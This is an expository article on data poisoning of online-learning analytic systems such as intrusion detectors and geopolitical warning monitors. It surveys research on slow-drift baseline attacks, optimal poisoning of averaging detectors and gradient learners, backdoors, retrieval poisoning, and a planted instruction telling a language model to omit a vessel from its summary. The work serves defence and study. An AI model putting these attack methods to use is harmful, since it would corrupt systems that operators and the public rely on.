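# Manipulation of Analytic Systems That Learn from Live Data

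## Why analytic systems need live data, and what that exposes

An analytic system is software that turns incoming data into assessments, alerts or forecasts that people act on. Banks use such systems to spot fraud, network operators to catch intruders, and intelligence services to warn of attacks. These systems need live data, which keeps arriving from outside while they are in use, because the world they describe keeps changing. Some of that data comes from people who would benefit from a wrong answer. Security researchers use the term "data poisoning" for placing or altering data to make a system that learns from it behave as the manipulator wants.

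Many analytic systems run on online algorithms, a computer science term for algorithms that process data as it arrives, without waiting for the full set. The kind that matters here also updates itself from that data. "Online" doesn't refer to the internet in this sense, so a detector with no connection except a cable from a seismometer can be online. A chatbot on a public website is not online if its model and stored memory stay fixed, even though anyone can type into it.

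### Why a frozen model goes stale

A warning system for a narrow strait between two hostile states might take in news in several languages, readings from coastal radar and underwater microphones, and the positions that merchant ships broadcast by radio. Each morning it would issue a risk score, along with an alert when the risk is high.

Suppose the engineers train the system's model on two years of data and never update it. A new port then opens up the coast and traffic doubles. A newspaper that counts heavily in the score changes hands, and the new editor puts the navy on the front page every day. A technician replaces an old radar with a more sensitive one. Nobody means any harm, but the system now compares each day with outdated conditions in the strait. It will keep raising alarms over the new port's ferries, and the staff will eventually stop reading them. Statisticians use the term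 concept drift for a change over time in the process that produces the data, which makes an older model wrong.

*Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) describes security tools that hold a profile of normal activity on a computer network and flag large departures from it. A profile might record, for example, that web traffic takes up 13% of the bandwidth during working hours. The guide warns that a profile that never changes eventually becomes inaccurate and has to be replaced.

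Geopolitical warning has the same problem, with higher stakes. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) studied it in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. They reviewed the literature, interviewed officials, academics and vendors, and judged in April 2025 that no AI system could yet predict flashpoints reliably. They saw more promise in closely tracking conflict risk indicators and rapidly generating scenarios after a shock. They also describe a monitor that would run day and night, assessing troop movements or political unrest as they happen. These tools would give policymakers time to deter, negotiate or move forces before a crisis breaks.

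Time is also why such a system cannot rely on old data. Some of the models Balakrishnan and colleagues surveyed score a country's instability years ahead, but those that predict where an event will happen usually look a week ahead or less. Their interviewees also complained that current systems tend to "fight the last war" they trained on. So the middle phase of the plan they recommend is a family of models that staff would review, retrain and reweight overnight, over several cycles, with a human in the loop. Companies would build large models of whole regions from open internet data, and agencies would run smaller ones on secret material.

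The plan by Balakrishnan and colleagues would draw on phone records, satellite imagery, leaked documents and even dating apps, which can reveal where soldiers are. The news story they cite on dating apps is about Ukraine and Russia using fake profiles to trick soldiers, so at least one of the proposed sources already contains deliberate fakes. Balakrishnan and colleagues call detecting hidden, poisoned or corrupted data a critical technical challenge, and they list better measures of provenance (the record of where data came from, who handled it and whether anyone changed it) among the breakthroughs still to come. Because the plan is a proposal, it is good evidence of what designers want to build but no evidence of how the resulting system would hold up against an opponent.

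### What a system assumes

In practice, a system's assumptions are stored numbers and settings, and in the strait there are four kinds to distinguish.

The baseline is the system's current estimate of what is normal, against which it compares new data. It usually comes from a window of recent data, such as the last 30 days. The learned weights are numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how much, say, a burst of naval radio traffic adds to the risk score. The alarm threshold sets how far a reading must stray from the baseline before the system alerts anyone. The system also gives each source a level of trust, which matters most when sources disagree, as when radar shows an empty sea but ship broadcasts show twenty vessels.

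Trust is the hardest of these to inspect. An engineer may have written a rule that radar outranks broadcasts. More often, nobody chose the weights, and a news agency has influence because its reports happened to precede past crises in the training data. Balakrishnan and colleagues want developers to check that streams of information "with different pedigrees" carry appropriate weight. This is sensible advice, but it is much harder to follow when the weights change every night.

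### How live data changes the output

Retraining is the most thorough way for a system to learn from live data. Each night the strait system adds the day's data to its training set and adjusts its weights. An adversary who slips false reports into that set can teach the model, for example, that a certain pattern of tanker movements is harmless. The effect appears only after the next training run. Deleting the false reports from the archive doesn't change the weights, so engineers must retrain from clean data or go back to an older copy of the model.

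Data can also change a baseline without a training run. Suppose that ten ships a day normally loiter near an undersea cable in the strait. The baseline is the average of the previous 30 days, and the system sends an alert when the day's count exceeds it by more than half. The alert threshold is therefore 15, and thirty ships on a single morning would exceed it. But if an adversary adds one ship every four days, the count never rises more than about a third above the baseline, so the system sends no alert. On day 80 there are thirty ships over the cable, and the threshold has risen to nearly 39. If the system counts radio broadcasts and the adversary can fake them, the ships don't need to exist.

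In 2007, Scarfone and Mell described how an attacker can start with occasional malicious activity and slowly increase it. If the change is slow enough, the software may absorb the activity into its profile of normal behaviour. They added that the attacker may already be active while the software builds its first profile, and said that products of this type commonly include malicious activity in their profiles by accident.

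The developers of such detectors knew this too. SRI, a research institute in California, developed a detector called NIDES that "adaptively learns what is normal" for each user, group and remote host on a computer system. It updated its historical profiles daily and gave old data less and less weight. SRI's own teaching slides listed the difficulties of the statistical approach, including that an attacker could defeat it by "slowly moving to a new norm". Giving old data less weight keeps a detector current but also makes it less secure.

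Newer systems also keep a looser kind of baseline in written memory. A language model in the strait system might keep notes on what each fishing fleet usually does and reread them the next day. A false note then affects every later assessment that draws on it, even though the model's weights have not changed.

The remaining route is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from what the search returned. An analyst might use it to ask why the risk score rose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a financial assistant that is asked for a company's net income and adds the company's results to the text the model works from. Anyone who can plant a false document in the collection can change the answer.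 This attack, called retrieval poisoning, needs no training run or gradual build-up. It takes effect the first time a search finds the document and ends when somebody deletes the document, unless the false answer has by then entered a memory or a training set.

Vassilev and colleagues explain that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so a planted page can contain instructions as well as false facts. For example, a shipping bulletin might include an instruction to leave a certain vessel out of the model's summary.

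### Why cutting the network link does not help

Balakrishnan and colleagues expect agencies to keep their models on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks, so that hostile actors cannot reach them. This is a sound way to stop someone from stealing a model or tampering with its files.

The strait system still needs current news, radar tracks and ship positions, so if it has no network connection, a clerk has to bring them in on a disk. That disk can carry a false position report as easily as a true one. The air gap blocks commands from outside but doesn't stop false data, which is all an attacker needs to poison the system.

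An air gap still has some value here. It creates a single point where people can inspect incoming data. It also denies the adversary what Vassilev and colleagues call query access, the ability to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Query access makes an attack much easier to tune. A patient adversary could still learn something by watching whether the patrol boats leave harbour.

### What an adversary can do, and to what end

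Adding data is the easiest capability for an adversary to obtain. Anyone can publish an article or post a rumour, and someone with a transmitter can broadcast the position of a ship that isn't there. Because the adversary cannot remove the honest data, the attack's effect depends heavily on the attacker's share, written ν, which is the fraction of incoming data that the adversary controls. If the adversary supplies 5 of every 100 ship reports, ν is 0.05.

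Altering data requires more access, because the adversary must change records that somebody else produced, for example by editing a public database or changing the labels a model uses to learn which past events were attacks. Vassilev and colleagues treat control over labels separately because some attacks work without it. In those attacks, the poisoned examples have correct labels, so a person who checks the labels will find nothing wrong.

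Controlling a source is an even stronger form of manipulation. A government that owns a news agency, or a company that runs a network of sensors, can be truthful for years and then lie for a week, once the system has learned to rely on its data. The owner can also withhold data, and a system may treat the gap as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Finally, an adversary can break into the pipeline, the software that collects, cleans and stores the data and feeds it to the model. From there they can directly change the model's weights, the threshold or the source code, even if the system learns nothing.

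What an attacker knows about a system is separate from what the attacker can do to it. Researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is that they show how bad things could get. The results are a poor guide to what a particular opponent will manage. But an attacker can raise a baseline step by step with little more than a rough idea of how much change goes unnoticed.

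The adversary in the strait may want to hide one thing, such as a flotilla gathering for an attack, while the system keeps working properly everywhere else. The adversary may instead want to fake one thing, using phantom ships and matching news stories to send the coastguard to the wrong end of the strait. Both can take the form of adversarial drift, which is false data that imitates or masks a real change in the world. A cruder aim is to make the whole system useless, for example by setting off so many false alarms that the staff switch it off.

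In the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, hiding and faking are both integrity violations, and wrecking the system is an availability breakdown. The taxonomy also covers the theft of private information, which does not change what a system reports. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, divides poisoning into untargeted, targeted and backdoor attacks. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a hidden trigger, a certain phrase or pattern, appears, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. A backdoor suits an adversary who wants to hide one thing on one day, and it is hard to find beforehand because ordinary tests never contain the trigger.

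### Poisoning, intrusion and disguise

A poisoner can often use the inputs a system's owner has deliberately left open, while an ordinary intruder needs access the owner never meant to give. Hershkovitz's central point is that the adversary doesn't have to hack the code or the network, only to place corrupted material where a system is likely to take it in. He also contrasts poisoning with propaganda, which works only if people see it. Poisoning can work even if the analyst who reads the strait's morning risk score never sees the planted articles behind it.

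Engineers can fix the software flaw that allowed a break-in, but after data poisoning there may be no flaw to fix, because the software processed the data it received exactly as its designers intended.

Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, complicate this division in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. They argue that intruders who used to want passwords and files now also target the outputs of AI systems, to slow those systems down, flood them with false positives or make them less accurate. They add that conventional intrusion is often more practical for someone who already has access than the mathematically refined attacks in academic papers. An adversary who can get into the strait system's servers is therefore unlikely to spend months faking ships. Poisoning is more likely where the servers are well guarded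 and the sources are open to all.

Disguise, which researchers call an evasion attack, is different from both. The adversary changes a single input so that the system misreads it, without changing the system itself. A warship that broadcasts a trawler's identity is evading detection, and if it sails without the disguise tomorrow, the system will catch it. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning, which happens while a model trains, from evasion, which happens after the model has gone into use. When a system learns from live data, evasion can also become poisoning. The disguised warship's track goes into the next training run with the label "trawler", and after enough such examples the system may pass similar warships with no disguise at all.

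The US Naval Research Laboratory studied this mixture of problems in a project from fiscal year 2017 through 2020. Its main objective, according to Collins and Dasgupta (2020) in *Adversarial Online Learning*, was to research and demonstrate the security vulnerabilities of online machine learning algorithms. The worry was that an adversary would feed deceptive data to algorithms meant to protect naval assets. Collins and Dasgupta saw uses for the work in attack as well as defence.

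They set the problem up as a game between a learner and an adversary. In what they called machine probing, the adversary sends inputs to find the learner's blind spots. In machine teaching, the adversary starts from the faulty model it wants and works backwards to the examples that would produce it, aiming to poison the learner in as few attempts as possible. As a counter-measure, they planned to wrap a second learner around the first to choose how to respond as the adversary changed tactics.

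The project clearly recognizes the problem, and Scarfone and Mell had already described the slow-drift attack in official guidance a decade earlier. But the project provides little evidence about poisoning. Most of the results that Collins and Dasgupta report concern disguise, such as altered characters that fool a text classifier or malware that passes for harmless software. Their main algorithm cut the cost of classifying product reviews and emails by 30–40% with no loss of accuracy while an adversary tampered with the texts.

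## Mathematical limits on how far an adversary can move a learning system

In the strait, an adversary who added one ship every four days raised the baseline until thirty ships over a cable looked normal. For simple detectors, mathematicians can work out how much false data such an attack needs and which settings would stop it. Kloft and Laskov (2010) did this in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* for a detector that compares each new item with the average of earlier ones. Engineers had used detectors of this type to catch network intrusions and check jet engines for odd vibrations.

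The detector represents each item as a point in space. For a ship, the coordinates might be its speed, its heading and its distance from the cable. The centre is the average of the n points the detector has stored, and the detector raises an alarm when a new point lies farther than a fixed radius r from the centre. It treats any closer point as normal and adds it to the average. The adversary wants to move the centre until a target point, which represents the hostile act and starts outside the radius, lies within it.

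### The best attack and its limits

Suppose the adversary can add points but can't change or delete anyone else's. Each false point has to land within a circle of radius r around the centre, or the detector will reject it. The new centre is a weighted average of the old centre and the new point, so only the part of the push that runs towards the target brings the centre closer to it. The best false point therefore sits on the line from the centre to the target, at the edge of the circle. Once the detector accepts it, the centre and the circle shift slightly towards the target, and the adversary can place the next point slightly farther out. Kloft and Laskov proved that no other choice moves such an average further.

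They measured progress by D, which is the distance the centre has moved towards the target divided by r. How fast D grows depends on what data the detector discards.

If the detector keeps everything, each new point counts for less than the one before. After n honest points, the first false point has a weight of 1/(n + 1), the next has 1/(n + 2), and so on. Each moves the centre by its weight times r, so after i false points

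D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

Displacement grows at most logarithmically with the number of false points, so an attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) of them to achieve a displacement of D. That number rises exponentially with D. Kloft and Laskov credit Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph with showing this in 2006, and give their own proof.

But a detector that keeps every point takes longer and longer to adapt to a new port. Detectors that must adapt therefore use a fixed window of n points. Each new point then has a weight of 1/n however long the detector has been running, so each false point moves the centre by r/n, and after i false points D = i/n. This formula is exact for a detector that stores only its centre and moves it by a fixed fraction each time. It holds on average for a detector that discards an old point at random, and Kloft and Laskov argue that discarding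 the oldest point is no safer.

So far every arriving point has been false, but normally honest data arrives too and pulls the centre back. If the adversary supplies a fraction ν of the points, each step has probability ν of pushing the centre forward by r/n. Otherwise an honest point arrives and pulls the centre back by D × r/n on average, where D is the displacement in units of r, because honest points still cluster around its starting position. The pull grows with D while the push stays the same. They balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν), however long the adversary continues.

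In one example, n = 1,000 and the target is 3r from the original centre. The edge of the circle has to reach the target, so the centre must move by 2r and D must reach 2.

| Detector | Displacement D after i false points | False points needed for D = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all data | at most ln(1 + i/n) | at least 6,389 |
| Keeps a window of n points | i/n | 2,000 |
| Keeps a window of n points, attacker's share is ν | at most ν/(1 − ν) on average | out of reach on average unless ν exceeds two thirds |

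With a 5% share, D can reach at most about 0.05, less than 3% of the way to 2. The adversary gets halfway to that limit after about 730 arrivals, about 36 of them false, and has little to gain by continuing. Going further requires a larger share of the data, which can be expensive on a busy source.

### What the ceiling depends on

The ceiling does not protect the ship counter in the strait, because each data point there is a daily total, and an adversary who adds two ships every day alters every point. Even if most of the ships are not the adversary's, no unaltered total arrives to pull the average back. In the formula, ν is then 1 and there is no ceiling. The same is true of any system that adds up its inputs before it learns from them, such as one that learns from a daily count of hostile news articles. The ship counter is also vulnerable because its margin is half the baseline rather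 than a fixed distance, so the largest increase that passes without an alarm grows as the baseline rises.

Kloft and Laskov also assumed that the detector starts clean and that the honest points come from one unchanging distribution, centred where the detector started. The second assumption rules out concept drift, which is the reason for having a window. If honest traffic drifts towards the target, it moves the centre in that direction and leaves the adversary less distance to cover.

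They assume that the adversary knows the algorithm, the data and the exact position of the centre at all times. This is generous to the adversary, which makes the upper limit more reassuring. They defend the assumption with a standard principle of security engineering, that a safeguard shouldn't rely on keeping its design secret, and point out that anyone who can watch the same traffic can rebuild roughly the same model.

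The ceiling also applies only to the average value of D, and individual results can vary more when the window is small. Kloft and Laskov gave a bound on the variance of D. For a 5% share and a long attack, it implies a standard deviation of at most about 0.02 when the window holds 1,000 points and about 0.14 when it holds 30. An adversary who can observe the centre can wait to act until it has moved further than average.

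One more assumption was so artificial that they went on to remove it. In the first version of the proof, the detector keeps learning from honest points even after the circle has moved and left them outside. A real detector would reject those points. The honest data would lose some of its pull, and the adversary's effective share would grow. So they added a rule: if the rate of false alarms goes above a limit α, the system goes back to a safe copy and stops learning for a while. Under this rule, and if the honest data spreads evenly around its centre, the expected displacement is at most

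(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

If the adversary controls 5% of the data and false alarms are limited to 0.5%, the ceiling rises only from 0.053 to 0.058. But an adversary who only wants to keep the detector from learning could exploit the rule by deliberately setting off false alarms. Kloft and Laskov did not analyze attacks with junk data.

### The test on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the bounds on 2,950 harmless web server requests recorded at a German research institute. They added 69 attacks from 20 classes, generated with Metasploit, a toolkit for testing whether software can be broken into. Their detector described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. They trained it on 250 harmless requests and set r so that about one harmless request in a thousand would cause an alarm.

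In this detector, each new point replaces its nearest neighbour, so a crowd of similar false points should mostly replace one another. To get round this, the simulated adversary works out, for each stored point, the best position from which a false point would replace it, and then picks the swap that helps the attack most. In simulations on artificial data, D still grew linearly under this attack, and it grew faster when the points had more coordinates.

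The same happened with the web traffic. D rose about half as fast as in the i/n formula, and the attacks succeeded after overwriting between 0 and 35% of the training points. Each of the 20 exploits needed fewer than 90 false requests.

This is far easier than the worked example, which placed the exploit at 3r. In a separate measurement with 1,000 training requests, the exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the circle, depending on the class. An attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of traffic to reach them. Kloft and Laskov then simulated the attack for the farthest exploit, for which they had calculated the 15.2% figure. The attack failed with a 14% share and succeeded with 16%.

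The formula is accurate, but the protection it offers depends on how unusual the hostile act is by the detector's measure. With a 5% share and the 0.5% limit on false alarms, the ceiling of 0.058 equals the distance to the nearest exploit, which leaves no safety margin. A fleet massing in the strait may well be a 3r event, but one trawler dragging its anchor over a cable probably isn't.

The adversary's task was harder in some ways in the experiment than in the theory. A point in the detector's space doesn't always correspond to a valid web request, so the researchers had to approximate it by stitching together pieces of real ones. They proposed putting the result in a part of the request that servers ignore. The researchers warn that the stitched requests can be very long, which makes them conspicuous.

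### Steering a model towards a chosen answer

A centre is one location, but a trained model has many weights, and an adversary may want a particular set of wrong ones. The usual way to update weights from a stream is online gradient descent, which after each example computes

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ(∇ℓ(wₜ, xₜ, yₜ) + ∇Ω(wₜ)).

Here wₜ denotes the weights at step t, xₜ the new example (say, a ship's track) and yₜ its label (say, "trawler"). The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on that example. Its gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it slightly reduces the error. Ω is a penalty that keeps the weights small, and the learning rate ηₜ sets the size of the step. An adversary who sets xₜ or yₜ therefore controls the direction of the step.

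The averaging detector is the special case of this rule in which the loss is half the squared distance between the centre and the new point, and there is no penalty. The centre then moves a fraction ηₜ of the way to each new point. A constant rate of 1/n gives the detector with a fixed window, and a rate that shrinks as 1/(n + i) gives the detector that keeps every point.

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, asked which examples in a stream an adversary should alter. Their adversary may change up to K examples and knows the whole stream in advance. The learner forces every example into a fixed range, which rules out extremely large values. The problem is hard because one altered example affects all the later weights. Wang and Chaudhuri traced that effect through each subsequent update and then adjusted the example in the direction that did the most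 damage.

The attacks were tested on streams of 400 examples, against models that told handwritten 1s from 7s, sandals from boots, and spam from ordinary email. They worked better than flipping labels, and better than an earlier attack designed for training data that doesn't arrive in order. They were much less effective on an artificial data set with only two features.

The best positions in the stream to attack depended on the adversary's goal. When only the final model mattered, as it would if the adversary needed it to fail on one known date, attacks against a learner with a constant or slowly shrinking learning rate mostly altered examples near the end of the stream. When every intermediate model mattered, as it would with a risk score that people read each morning, the attacks focused more on the beginning.

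### Planning an attack without knowing the future

A real adversary doesn't know next week's ship reports. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, dropped that assumption and treated poisoning as a problem of optimal control, the mathematics engineers use to steer aircraft and run chemical plants. At each step the adversary sees the current model and the example that has just arrived, and may alter the example before the model learns from it. The step has a cost,

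λ × (distance between the model and the adversary's target model) + (size of the alteration),

where λ sets how much the adversary cares about the target compared with the price of tampering. The adversary wants to keep the total cost over time as low as possible, with later costs counting for slightly less.

Minimising that total would require knowing what data is coming. Zhang and colleagues had the adversary estimate future data from the data seen so far, plan a series of alterations, carry out only the first, and then plan again. In a small test, a learner was tracking two clusters centred on −1 and +1, and the adversary wanted it to place them at −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the adversary's total was 3,643 with no attack, 1,265 with the planning attack, and 1,256 when the attacker knew all the future data.

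A greedy attacker, who minimised only the cost of the current step, managed just 3,372. The planning attacker made large, high-cost alterations early on to get the model near the target, then needed only small ones to keep it there. On all ten tasks with real data, the greedy attack did little better than no attack. The planning attacker matched the all-knowing attacker on the seven tasks where it could look 80 steps ahead.

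Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the adversary loses by not knowing the true distribution of the data. The limit shrinks as the adversary's estimate of the distribution improves, but it is very loose. With the discount factor they used in their experiments, it exceeds the most the adversary could lose unless the estimate is within about 1% of the truth. The experiments are therefore better evidence that not knowing future data hardly matters to the adversary. However, they assume an adversary who can intercept and rewrite any item in the stream, which requires more access than publishing false reports.

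### When a steady push causes a sudden failure

How wrong does a model become if the attack never stops? Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, worked this out with a "teacher-student" model, a standard device in the theory of learning. A teacher supplies correct labels, a student learns from them, and an adversary in between changes the labels to make the student learn a target model instead. The adversary pays for each change, and C is the price. Let d be the student's final position on a scale from 0, the correct model, to 1, the target. For a linear model that learns from large batches, the best attack gives

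d = 1/(C + 1).

The student thus moves smoothly towards the target as C falls, but its accuracy does not change smoothly. Suppose the target is the exact opposite of the correct model and gets every yes-or-no question wrong. The student's final weights are then (1 − 2d) times the correct ones. As long as d is below one half, the weights still point in the right direction and every answer is right. When C falls below 1, d passes one half, the weights change sign and every answer is wrong. An operator who checked only accuracy would not notice the attack until then.

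With small batches the change is more gradual, but the attack is stronger. At C = 1, greedy attacks bring the student to 0.5 on the scale when batches are very large, 0.55 when they hold ten examples and 0.75 when the student learns from one example at a time. Larger batches weaken the attack because the adversary in this version must apply the same change to the whole batch. An adversary who tailors each label does equally well at any batch size.

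Margiotta and colleagues also considered an adversary who can alter only a share ν of the labels in each batch. For large batches, d is then 1/(C/ν + 1). With C = 1 and a 5% share, this is 0.048, close to the 0.053 for the averaging detector. But if tampering carries no penalty (C = 0), d rises to 1 whatever the share. The labels in this model are numbers with no upper limit, so 5% of them can outweigh the other 95% if the adversary exaggerates each about twentyfold. The averaging detector avoids this problem because r limits the influence of any one point. Capping the attacker's share is therefore not enough unless each point's influence is also capped, which input filters try to do.

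Greedy attacks, in which the adversary looks only one step ahead, failed for Zhang and colleagues but did almost as well in the 2023 analysis as an attacker who knew the future. The 2023 version differs by giving that one step a large weight, tuned on past data to reflect how long each observation keeps affecting the model. This attack needs much less computing power than full planning.

Margiotta and colleagues saw the same collapse in accuracy when they attacked image classifiers, including two large networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, in which only the last layer was still learning. None of the models had defences, and the clean data didn't drift.

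### Does a long memory protect?

Attacking an averaging detector takes exponentially more effort if the detector keeps all its data. Yet Wang and Chaudhuri found that learners whose learning rate decays quickly, in proportion to 1/t, were more vulnerable than those with a constant or slowly decaying rate. The two results seem to contradict each other, because an averaging detector that keeps all its data has a learning rate that shrinks like 1/t.

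The adversary's arrival time explains most of the conflict. Kloft and Laskov let the detector see n clean points first, so the steps are already small when the adversary arrives. In Wang and Chaudhuri's experiments, the adversary could alter the stream from its first example, when the steps were largest. The attacks concentrated on these early examples when the learning rate decayed quickly. The learner had started from a model trained on clean data, but the learning rate did not reflect that training, so the first few examples could override it. Wang and Chaudhuri offer this explanation as a conjecture.

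An averaging detector with full recall is much easier to move early, when it has few honest points in memory. The adversary needs more than 6,000 false points to reach D = 2 if the detector already holds 1,000 honest points, but ten are enough if it holds only one.

A long memory also slows recovery. To undo half of a displacement, a detector that keeps every point needs as many new honest points as it has already stored. After the attack in the worked example, that would be more than 7,000 points, while a detector that updates with a fixed weight of 1/1,000 needs about 700.

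Long memory therefore protects whatever the system learned first, true or false. This adds weight to Scarfone and Mell's old warning that an attacker may already be active while the software builds its first profile. Engineers who reset the learning rate after an upgrade without checking the next batch of data also give the adversary a second opportunity like the one at the beginning of the stream. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no model depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging many recent versions of the weights, but they didn't test this.

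### Guarantees against an adversary who adapts

Most proofs that a learner can withstand poisoning concern an adversary who corrupts a data set once, before training begins. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) extended them to an adversary who watches the model and adjusts each false point in response. As with the averaging detector, each arriving point has a fixed probability of being false. The result is a certificate, a proven upper limit on the damage any such adversary can do.

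To compute the certificate, Bose and colleagues assign a score to every possible state of the model. They then find a number B such that, whatever the adversary does, the damage at each step is at most B plus the expected fall in the score. Over a long run the rises and falls in the score cancel out, so the average damage can't exceed B. The hard part is choosing scores that make B small, which they did for running averages and linear classifiers. They also used the certificates to choose settings that balance accuracy against robustness. In tests on images where the adversary controlled 1 to 5% of the data, none of the attacks they tried did more damage than the certified limit.

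This guarantee covers long-run averages, but an adversary in the strait may need the system to fail on only one night. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) considers such an adversary, who corrupts part of the training data to cause an error on one particular case. Classical learning theory assumes that the training data and the test case are independent. An adversary who knows which night the flotilla will sail, and poisons the data to cause an error that night, breaks this assumption, so the classical guarantees no longer apply.

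Neither approach deals with honest data that changes over time. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied models that learn from a sequence of data sets, or tasks, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous model. They proved that if an adversary can poison a constant fraction of the tasks and shift the data in a consistent direction, then in some cases no choice of penalty guarantees that the model's error will shrink to zero, even if each shift is limited in size. The poisoned data looks statistically the same as a legitimate change in the world, which is also a problem for drift detectors. A penalty strong enough to block the attack would therefore also keep the model from learning real changes.

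The theorem applies to one family of learning methods and rules out only a guarantee of eventually perfect learning, which is a demanding standard. An error that never disappears can still be small. The averaging detector with a 5% attacker has a lasting displacement of about 0.05, so it fails the standard set by Hu and Duan but may still be usable.

They also found two situations in which a defender can succeed. If the adversary poisons only a fixed number K of T tasks, a check that compares consecutive updates and discards suspicious pairs keeps the error to the order of K²/T, which goes to zero as clean tasks accumulate. This proof covers linear models. If the adversary poisons many tasks but only adds noise of limited size that averages to zero, the model still converges, though more slowly. Fake ships that all make one end of the strait look busier shift the data in a consistent direction,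 so the negative result applies if the adversary can keep sending them.

In an experiment with 100 image-classification tasks, ten of them poisoned, the check detected every attack. Accuracy had stayed stable on one of the two data sets despite the poisoning, much as in the teacher-student analysis.

### From simple models to large ones

Nearly all of these proofs concern averages or linear models, while an analytic system may contain a neural network with billions of weights. The proofs carry over fairly directly when engineers take a large network that somebody else has trained, freeze it, and train only a small linear layer on top, as they often do. Bose and colleagues did this with the language model BERT to predict how helpful people would find an answer, and Hu and Duan did it with an image model. Only the linear layer then learns from live data, so a bound for linear models can apply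 to it. The bound doesn't cover false material that got into the frozen network during its original training.

When the whole network keeps learning, attacks on simple models carry over better than the guarantees proved for those models. An attack that works on a simple model is worth trying on a large one, and the accuracy collapse that Margiotta and colleagues derived for linear models also appeared in a small image network that was updating all its weights. An upper bound such as ν/(1 − ν) requires a fixed radius and honest data that pulls the model straight back, and neither condition holds for a large network. Bose and colleagues leave certificates for deep networks to future work.

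Theory and measurement also disagree on how damage grows with the amount of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, proved that damage grows as the square of the poisoned share if the model's error varies smoothly with that share and the clean model is at its optimum. An experiment prompted the proof. They trained language models on text with different amounts of corruption and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage followed a power law, but the exponent wasn't a whole number and changed with model size and training length. They measured the general loss of quality, so the results don't show how easily someone could plant one chosen falsehood.

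Halder and colleagues traced a possible cause in a simplified model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. The learner has to trim extreme values to limit the poison, which also removes some of what it needs to learn. The exponent then depends on how much data there is per dimension of the problem. Under the square law, reducing the poisoned share of a data set from 1% to 0.1% would cut the damage a hundredfold. In one version of the simplified model, with moderately heavy tails (a tail parameter of 4), the same reduction cuts the damage about 32-fold if data is plentiful, and less than fivefold if the number of examples only keeps pace with the number of dimensions.

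## Experiments on hiding and faking trends

The detector that Kloft and Laskov analyzed compares each new point with an average. Many analytic systems must also detect changes in the data as a whole, such as hostile articles becoming more frequent or ships spending longer near a cable. An adversary can try to hide or fake such a change. Most of the evidence on these attacks comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers add false data to recorded or simulated data and measure the resulting errors.

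### How software detects a change

The simplest method is a running baseline like the one in the strait's ship counter. It catches large jumps but misses a small rise that lasts for weeks, because no single reading is unusual enough.

A cumulative sum catches small, lasting rises by adding them up. At each step t the software computes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − b) − k),

where xₜ is the new reading, b is the baseline and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. A reading that exceeds the baseline by more than k makes the sum grow, and a lower reading makes it shrink back towards zero. The alarm sounds when the sum passes a level h.

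Other detectors compare an old window of data with a new one. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, splits its stored data into an older and a newer part and signals a change when their averages differ by more than a threshold. Its window grows while the data is stable and shrinks after a change. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey that also tests 15 detectors, sorts them into methods based on control charts, windows and ensembles. Many detectors track a classifier's mistakes instead of the data, since a model with a rising error rate is probably out of date.

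Whereas an intrusion detector sends its alarm to a person, a system that learns from a stream often sends it to the learning software, as Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) explain in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. A warning signal makes the system store recent data in a buffer and train a new model on it in the background. If a drift signal follows, the new model replaces the old one. An adversary who can set off both signals can therefore get the system to replace a good model with one trained on false data.

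*Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), a review of ways to protect power grids, recommends ADWIN for measurements streamed from grid sensors. It also advises giving recent data priority in building the model when it conflicts with past assumptions. This is good advice when customers change how much power they use, but it also helps an adversary who supplies the recent data.

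### A slow ramp and a short burst

Suppose a detector uses a cumulative sum with an allowance k of 0.5 standard deviations and an alarm level h of 5. An adversary raises the readings by 0.025 standard deviations at every step. The example ignores noise to keep the arithmetic simple.

With a fixed baseline of zero, the sum stays at zero for 20 steps, until the readings exceed the allowance. It then grows faster and faster, and the alarm sounds at step 40, when the data has moved by one standard deviation.

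If the baseline is instead an exponential average, it moves 5% of the way towards each new reading after the detector has compared the two. The gap between reading and baseline shrinks by 5% at each step as the baseline catches up, and grows by 0.025 as the data climbs. These effects balance at a gap of 0.025/0.05 = 0.5, which is exactly the allowance, so the sum stays at zero.

| Step | Data (standard deviations) | Sum with fixed baseline | Gap with moving baseline |
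|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 5.25 (alarm) | 0.44 |
| 100 | 2.5 | alarm already raised | just under 0.5 |
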